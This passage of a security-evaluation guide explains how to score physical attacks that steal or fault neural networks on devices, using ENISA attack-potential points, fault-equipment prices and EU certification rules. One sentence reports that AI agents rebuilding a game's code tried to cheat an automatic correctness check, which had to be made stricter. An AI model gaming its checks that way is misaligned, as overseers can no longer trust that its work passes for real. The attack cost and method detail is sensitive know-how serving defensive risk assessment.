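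| Time | Under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8, over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, several kinds of expert 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5, known to only a few individuals 9/not practical |
| Units needed | Under 10 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
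| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several bespoke kinds 7/8 |
| Special samples | Public or not needed 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 (identification only) |

A proficient attacker can follow instructions and use ordinary tools with the help of their manuals. An expert can carry out an attack from a newly published paper or invent a new attack. Restricted information is information that a manufacturer shares under a non-disclosure agreement. The category of equipment depends mainly on its price. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything above that is bespoke. Special samples are units on which the evaluator can switch off protections or choose the secrets.

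The evaluator adds the points for both parts. The higher the total for the easiest successful attack, the stronger the attackers the product can resist:

| Band | Points needed |
|---|---|
| High | At least 31 |
| Moderate | At least 25 |
| Enhanced-Basic | At least 21 |
| Basic | At least 16 |
| No rating | Fewer than 16 |

A product gets "No rating", the worst result, if it doesn't resist even a basic attacker. The easiest successful attack determines the rating, so one overlooked weakness can lower it despite expensive protection elsewhere.

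### Scores for a fleet and for a single camera

The scores in this example are illustrative. Suppose an expert needs more than a month and an electromagnetic probe to copy the weights from a camera. That gives 5 points for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for specialised equipment. Using public information and fewer than ten cameras adds no points, so identification scores 13.

The exploitation score depends on what the cameras have in common. ENISA awards no exploitation points if the attacker has already found a master key that all units share, because the attack instructions can include the key. ENISA wrote this rule for keys, but it also suits shared weights, because someone who has copied the weights from one camera already has the weights of the others. The total stays at 13, in the lowest band, even though the attack took an expert more than a month.

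Suppose every camera has different weights, perhaps because each one learns from its owner's recordings. An attacker who wants the weights of a particular camera then has to repeat the measurement on that camera. If this takes under a week for a proficient person with specialised equipment, exploitation scores 4 + 2 + 4 = 10, and the total is 23. But a competitor who only wants a working model can stop after the first camera, so for that attacker the total is still 13.

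In the third case, the attacker wants to cause a fault in one installed camera. Identification again takes an expert more than a month. Repeating the fault on the target takes a proficient person less than a day, so exploitation scores 3 + 2 + 4 = 9.

| Illustrative attack | Identification | Exploitation | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights that all cameras share | 13 | 0 | 13 | No rating |
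| Copying the weights of one particular camera | 13 | 10 | 23 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Causing a fault in one installed camera | 13 | 9 | 22 | Enhanced-Basic |

Giving each camera its own encryption key would not raise the first score, because the cameras would still share the weights. To raise it, the developer would have to make the first theft harder, but the scale limits how much that can help. If the attacker uses public information, ordinary units and specialised equipment, identification scores at most 6 for time, 7 for expertise, 3 for units and 4 for equipment (including 1 point for needing several similar set-ups), for a total of 20, or "Basic". An attack that needs bespoke equipment rates higher, because ENISA says such equipment should lead to at least "Moderate".

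A chip package that is hard to remove can add a few points to an attack's score if the manufacturer includes the package in the evaluation. Suppose the fault attack needs a laser, and removing the package is likely to destroy the chip. ENISA adds 1 point for identification and 2 for exploitation, which raises the total from 22 to 25, or "Moderate". If the attacker used a laser to extract shared weights, the same package would raise the score for that attack only from 13 to 14.

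Destroying a few units barely changes an attack's rating. If a competitor needs ten cameras instead of nine, the attack scores 1 more point. ENISA treats an attack as impractical only when it uses up far more units. For a product with 20,000 copies, the limits are 1,025 units for identification and 248 for exploitation.

PSA Certified (2024), a certification scheme for chips in connected devices, uses the same points without the factor for special samples. Its worked examples show a similar gap in scores between shared and individual secrets. Finding a glitch that makes a chip accept unauthorised software takes an expert up to a month and scores 11 for identification. If the glitch exposes a key that all the chips share, anyone can load the software on other devices within an hour. Exploitation then scores only 2, for standard equipment, and the total is 13. If the attacker has to repeat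 the glitch on each device, exploitation scores 9 and the total is 20.

An attacker might use stolen weights to design a sticker that fools other cameras. They would need a printer to make it, so the 2 points for standard equipment could also apply to stolen weights. This would raise the first illustrative score from 13 to 15, which is still in the lowest band.

PSA Certified considers attacks that score up to 15 for Level 2 certification, up to 20 for Level 3, and up to 24 for Level 4. A chip fails if even one attack within the limit succeeds. But the scheme tests only the "root of trust", the part of the chip that protects keys and checks software. Evaluators assume that attackers can run their own code in the ordinary part. If a manufacturer runs a network there, the chip's certificate doesn't cover the weights.

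### From a laboratory result to a score

An analyst can't copy the time from a research paper straight into the table, because researchers often give themselves help that an attacker would lack. For example, in the experiments by Dumont and colleagues and by Gaine and colleagues, the program signalled when to fire the laser. ENISA lists such signals among the advantages of a special sample.

An evaluator who uses a special sample has to score the attack once for an attacker without the sample, and again for the work the evaluator did with points added for the sample. The lower score normally counts. The evaluator rates the attack as not practical if it would be impossible without the sample, the sample isn't public, and the manufacturer formally confirms that users can't access the function the sample provides.

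Side-channel attackers often need a practice device with known weights. Makers of smartcards can restrict access to such devices, but anyone can buy a Jetson Nano or a common microcontroller board and load their own network onto it. A practice device this easy to get scores 0 points. ENISA also considers sibling products, which are on sale and resemble the target but have fewer protections. If a sibling is easy to buy but attackers don't generally know that it can replace a restricted practice device, the evaluator gives 2 points.

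Rating an incomplete attack takes more judgement. When an experiment reveals only part of a secret, ENISA requires the evaluator to consider how an attacker would get the rest. *BarraCUDA* recovered less than 1% of an image classifier's parameters. To score the theft of the whole classifier, an analyst has to justify assuming that the remaining layers would also leak their weights. Later simulations suggest that weights in deep layers are much harder to extract.

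Evaluators may estimate the total time from a shorter test, but only if measurements or analysis show how the time grows. An attacker may also be able to shorten the attack by using more equipment. Analysing a million weights at *BarraCUDA*'s speed would take one computer more than 11 years, which exceeds the three to five years that ENISA suggests as a general limit for a practical attack. A hundred computers would take about six weeks. ENISA gives hundreds of linked PCs as an example of specialised equipment, so the same calculation could score 5 for time and 3 for equipment.

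When an attack combines several techniques, the evaluator scores the whole path once. Suppose an attacker spends two days finding the architecture and three days recovering the weights. The whole attack takes less than a week, so it scores 2 for time, the same as each step would score alone. If one expert does both steps, the evaluator also counts the expertise only once. ENISA considers the equipment for side-channel and fault attacks so similar that needing both adds just 1 point.

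The analyst then has to look for an easier path to the same goal. Suppose the weights are in an unencrypted file that a proficient person can copy in less than a day with a PC. Identification scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and exploitation scores 0. Nayan and colleagues could read almost half of the model files in the Android apps they collected, so this situation is common. Shielding the chip against probes would not improve such a product's rating until the developer also protected the file.

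### How much fault equipment costs

Breier and Hou (2022) compared published fault attacks in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* and found that many needed much less than the expensive laboratory such attacks are reputed to require. The table adds the category that each price suggests under ENISA's limits.

| Equipment | Price according to Breier and Hou | ENISA category by price |
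|---|---|---|
| Board for voltage glitches | About $30 | Standard |
| Platform for clock glitches | Under $130 | Standard |
| Homemade laser set-up | Under $500 | Standard |
| Commercial electromagnetic pulse generator | About $3,300 | Standard |
| Complete electromagnetic set-up | About $30,000 | Specialised |
| Complete laser set-up | About $100,000 | Specialised |
| Electron, ion or X-ray beam equipment | Millions of dollars | Bespoke |

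Researchers used the $30 board to attack secure parts of Intel and AMD processors, but they also needed detailed knowledge of those processors. Breier and Hou conclude that fault attacks are practical in many situations, especially when the attacker can physically reach the device.

Cheaper equipment can move an attack into a lower band. If the attacker in the third illustration could use standard equipment, identification would score 11 and exploitation 7. The total would fall from 22 to 18, which is in the "Basic" band.

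Price is not the only obstacle. A voltage glitch requires access to the power line, and a clock glitch doesn't work on a chip with an internal clock. An attacker using a laser has to open the chip and may have to thin the silicon, which can require another expensive machine. An electromagnetic pulse works through ordinary plastic packaging, which makes it a good compromise between price and precision.

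Most of the evidence also comes from attacks on cryptography, where a random error in one byte can help an attacker find a key. Breier and Hou note that most fault attacks on neural networks need the attacker to choose which bits to flip. Dumont and colleagues' laser attack, for example, worked by setting a few carefully chosen bits. A cheap tool that causes random errors may therefore be enough to break a cipher but not to control a neural network.

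Some fault attacks need no equipment near the target. CLKSCREW, for instance, is a program that can corrupt a random byte on a Nexus 6 phone by changing the voltage and frequency through the phone's own power management. If an attacker could write a similar program that worked unchanged on every phone of one type, a layman could run it in minutes, and exploitation would score 2 points instead of the 9 in the third illustration. Breier and Hou warn that risk assessments rarely consider faults caused from a distance.

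### Does AI reduce the expertise an attacker needs?

AI has made it much easier to figure out how a finished program works. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* describes how the developer Maurice Heumann reconstructed the source code of a 2009 video game in three months. His AI agents have rebuilt 99% of its functions, and 83% of the functions match the original byte for byte.

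The agents needed human help. The code they wrote in the first month was easy to read but wrong, and a reviewing agent failed to stop the mistakes. Heumann then added an automatic check that compared each rebuilt function with the original program. The agents tried to cheat, so he had to make it stricter.

Decompiling a game often took years before AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard after AI turns progress into a hollow*. In October 2026, the creator of the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced the closure of its public index and leaderboard because AI had turned progress into a numbers game. The creator says that unguided AI can produce code that matches the original but doesn't look like its developers' work. This is a problem for hobbyists who want to study a game, but it would matter little to a thief.

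The models have improved quickly. L'ADN's *Jeux vidéo, suite Adobe* reports that GPT-6 Astra solves 88% of reverse-engineering challenges at the first attempt, compared with just over half for the previous generation a few months earlier. Tools have also become easier to use. Tom's Hardware's *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere* explains that *Reverse Engineer Anything*, a popular toolkit, connects AI agents to decompilers and programs that read firmware images. Engadget's *AI software clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe* reports that people can use the toolkit on the firmware of televisions, refrigerators and other devices.

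This weakens protections that depend on reverse engineering being slow, such as custom file formats and networks compiled into machine code. An attacker who has rebuilt a network can run the copy and the original on the same inputs and compare their outputs. AI agents could use this comparison as an automatic check, much as Heumann's agents used the byte comparison.

Under ENISA's definitions, adapting an attack to a new product requires an expert. If AI agents can do the adapting, the attacker may only need to be proficient, which would reduce the identification score by 3. The scores of 23 and 22 in the illustration would fall to 20 and 19, both "Basic". If the attacker in the third case also had standard equipment, the total would drop to 15, the top of the lowest band. The score for shared weights, already in that band, would fall from 13 to 10.

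However, these reports are about software, and the illustrations are about hardware attacks. Someone still has to open the device, place the probe and record the traces. AI could help with the parts that involve code. The attack in *BarraCUDA*, for example, required studying Nvidia's compiled program to find the order of the sums. Since it is uncertain how much AI would help, an analyst can score a hardware attack twice, once assuming the attacker is an expert and once assuming a proficient attacker who uses AI.

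The cost of AI is also hard to rate. Heumann estimated that his project would cost about €1,200 with subscriptions and $200,000 to $250,000 at API prices. ENISA counts online services as equipment, so the same work could be rated as standard or close to bespoke equipment, depending on which price is used.

L'ADN also reports the programmer Eric S. Raymond's prediction that software secrecy is ending, except for code that never leaves a server. The same distinction applies to a network's weights, although a decompiler needs a file to work on, so it doesn't help against a chip whose memory the attacker can't read.

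### Where a neural network differs from a smartcard

The smartcard method suits rating an attacker who buys a product to steal its model. ENISA assumes that attackers can obtain units and study them without a time limit, as a competitor can after buying a camera from a shop.

This scale is less suited to attacks on someone else's device, because someone trying to cause a fault in a parked car, for example, may have only a few minutes beside it. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) has a separate scale for payment terminals, tachographs and similar equipment. That scale adds a factor called "window of opportunity" and assigns different points to the other factors. An expert scores 2 for identification instead of 5, and a fully working sample scores 4. An analyst therefore can't combine points from the two scales or compare their totals directly.

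Part of a stolen model can be valuable, whereas a stolen key is usually useful only when it is complete. In Hector and colleagues' simulations, an incomplete copy was almost as useful as the exact weights for making adversarial examples. The analyst therefore has to decide what counts as success before scoring the attack. Copying the exact weights could be impractical, while making a copy good enough to produce adversarial examples that fool the original could be easy enough to score in the lowest band.

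The analyst similarly has to decide how to rate an attack's reliability. ENISA points out that one success in 10 or 100 attempts may be enough in some situations, such as when the attacker owns the device and can keep trying.

### Adding harm, motive and time to respond

Attack potential measures the effort an attack takes, but not the harm it would cause or the attacker's motive. A fault attack could score 22 both on a camera that identifies garden birds and on one that detects pedestrians for a car. An attacker has no reason to use a laser to copy weights that are already public, but a competitor might spend a lot to copy a face-recognition model whose licence costs $200,000 a year.

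The score also doesn't show whether anyone would notice the attack. A buyer who attacks their own camera at home is unlikely to be noticed, while someone who opens a camera in a shop might be. The owner may also need time to respond to a successful attack. ENISA takes this into account only when deciding whether an attack is practical. If a bank deactivates a lost card within days, an attack that takes a week to extract that card's own key is useless, but if all cards share a key, even a year-long attack may be worthwhile.

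A developer can't deactivate stolen weights. Replacing the model every six months could make a year-long extraction less attractive, but only if the old model is no longer worth having. An update may also stop adversarial examples designed for the old weights from working. The update protects only the devices that install it, and the attacker may be able to copy the new model too.

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, developed a method that combines likelihood and harm. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one type of attacker at a time, such as a customer or an employee. *FRAME* estimates how feasible each attack is and multiplies this by success rates from published experiments. It does this separately for digital and physical versions of the attack and combines the two likelihoods:

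L = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical)

The risk score is 10 × L × I, up to a maximum of 10, where L is the attack's combined likelihood and I is its impact. If an attack has a likelihood of 0.6 by digital means and 0.2 by physical means, its combined likelihood is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. With an impact of 0.5, its risk score is 3.4.

*FRAME*'s examples of physical attacks are stickers that fool a camera and attacks on sensors, so a low physical score for a device is not evidence that its chip resists probes or lasers.

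The questionnaire can also hide the main difference between a device and an API. If the owner answers that attackers see only the model's decisions, *FRAME* assigns zero risk to attacks that need scores or weights. That may be reasonable for a server, but attackers can sometimes get both from a device. Coqueret and colleagues recovered hidden scores from a microcontroller's emissions, and many phones store the weights in a readable file. For a device, the owner should answer based on what an attacker could extract, not what the app displays.

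Shapira and colleagues validated the method on six applications with help from experts and system owners. They point out that NIST's guidelines describe attacks and defences, but each owner must decide which risks matter most. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy does not include hardware access among an attacker's capabilities, so an analyst who starts from it has to add physical attacks separately.

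### What European rules cover

EUCC has detailed rules for physical attacks, but they weren't written for neural networks. The European Commission's regulation of December 2025 recommends protection profiles, which are standard sets of security requirements for a type of product. They cover passports, payment terminals, tachographs, secure chips and other products, but none is specifically for a neural network or an AI accelerator. One profile covers trusted execution environments, so a manufacturer could run a network inside a certified one. The certificate would cover the environment, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the weights never leave it unprotected.

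The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (European Commission, 2025) describes the categories of products that the Act treats as important or critical. The standards that support the Act cover physical attacks. The draft standard *prEN 50764:2026* (iTeh Standards, 2026) requires tamper-resistant microcontrollers and processors to resist attackers with "Moderate" or "High" potential.

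That means the easiest successful attack has to score at least 25, more than any of the three illustrative attacks. The draft uses Common Criteria and the guidance for smartcards. It applies to chips designed for secure storage and processing, so a company that puts a network on an ordinary microcontroller can't rely on it as evidence of protection.

### A procedure for the analyst

An analyst can combine these methods in the following order:

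1. Choose one attacker and one goal, such as a competitor who wants the weights or a burglar who wants a camera to miss a person. Decide how accurate the copy or how reliable the fault has to be.
2. List what the devices share, including weights, keys and software. Note whether the attacker needs one particular device or could use any of them.
3. Write down every path to the goal. Start with queries and readable files, then consider malware, debug ports, side channels and faults. Include paths that combine several techniques.
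4. Score each complete path with one scale. Use the smartcard scale for attackers who can buy the device, and consider the one for security boxes if their time with it is limited. Remove any help that the researchers had but the attacker would lack.
5. Give no exploitation points for a secret that the first attack reveals for the whole fleet. Add points only for work that the attacker has to repeat on each device.
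6. Score the easiest paths again with cheaper equipment and AI assistance. If the result moves to a lower band, plan for the lower one.
7. Estimate the harm, the attacker's motive, the chance of detection and the time needed to update the fleet. Keep these separate from the effort score, so that a difficult attack with severe consequences remains visible.
8. Protect the easiest path that could cause serious harm, then score the product again. The next path may be only a few points harder.
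9. Repeat the analysis when the model, the hardware or the available attack tools change.
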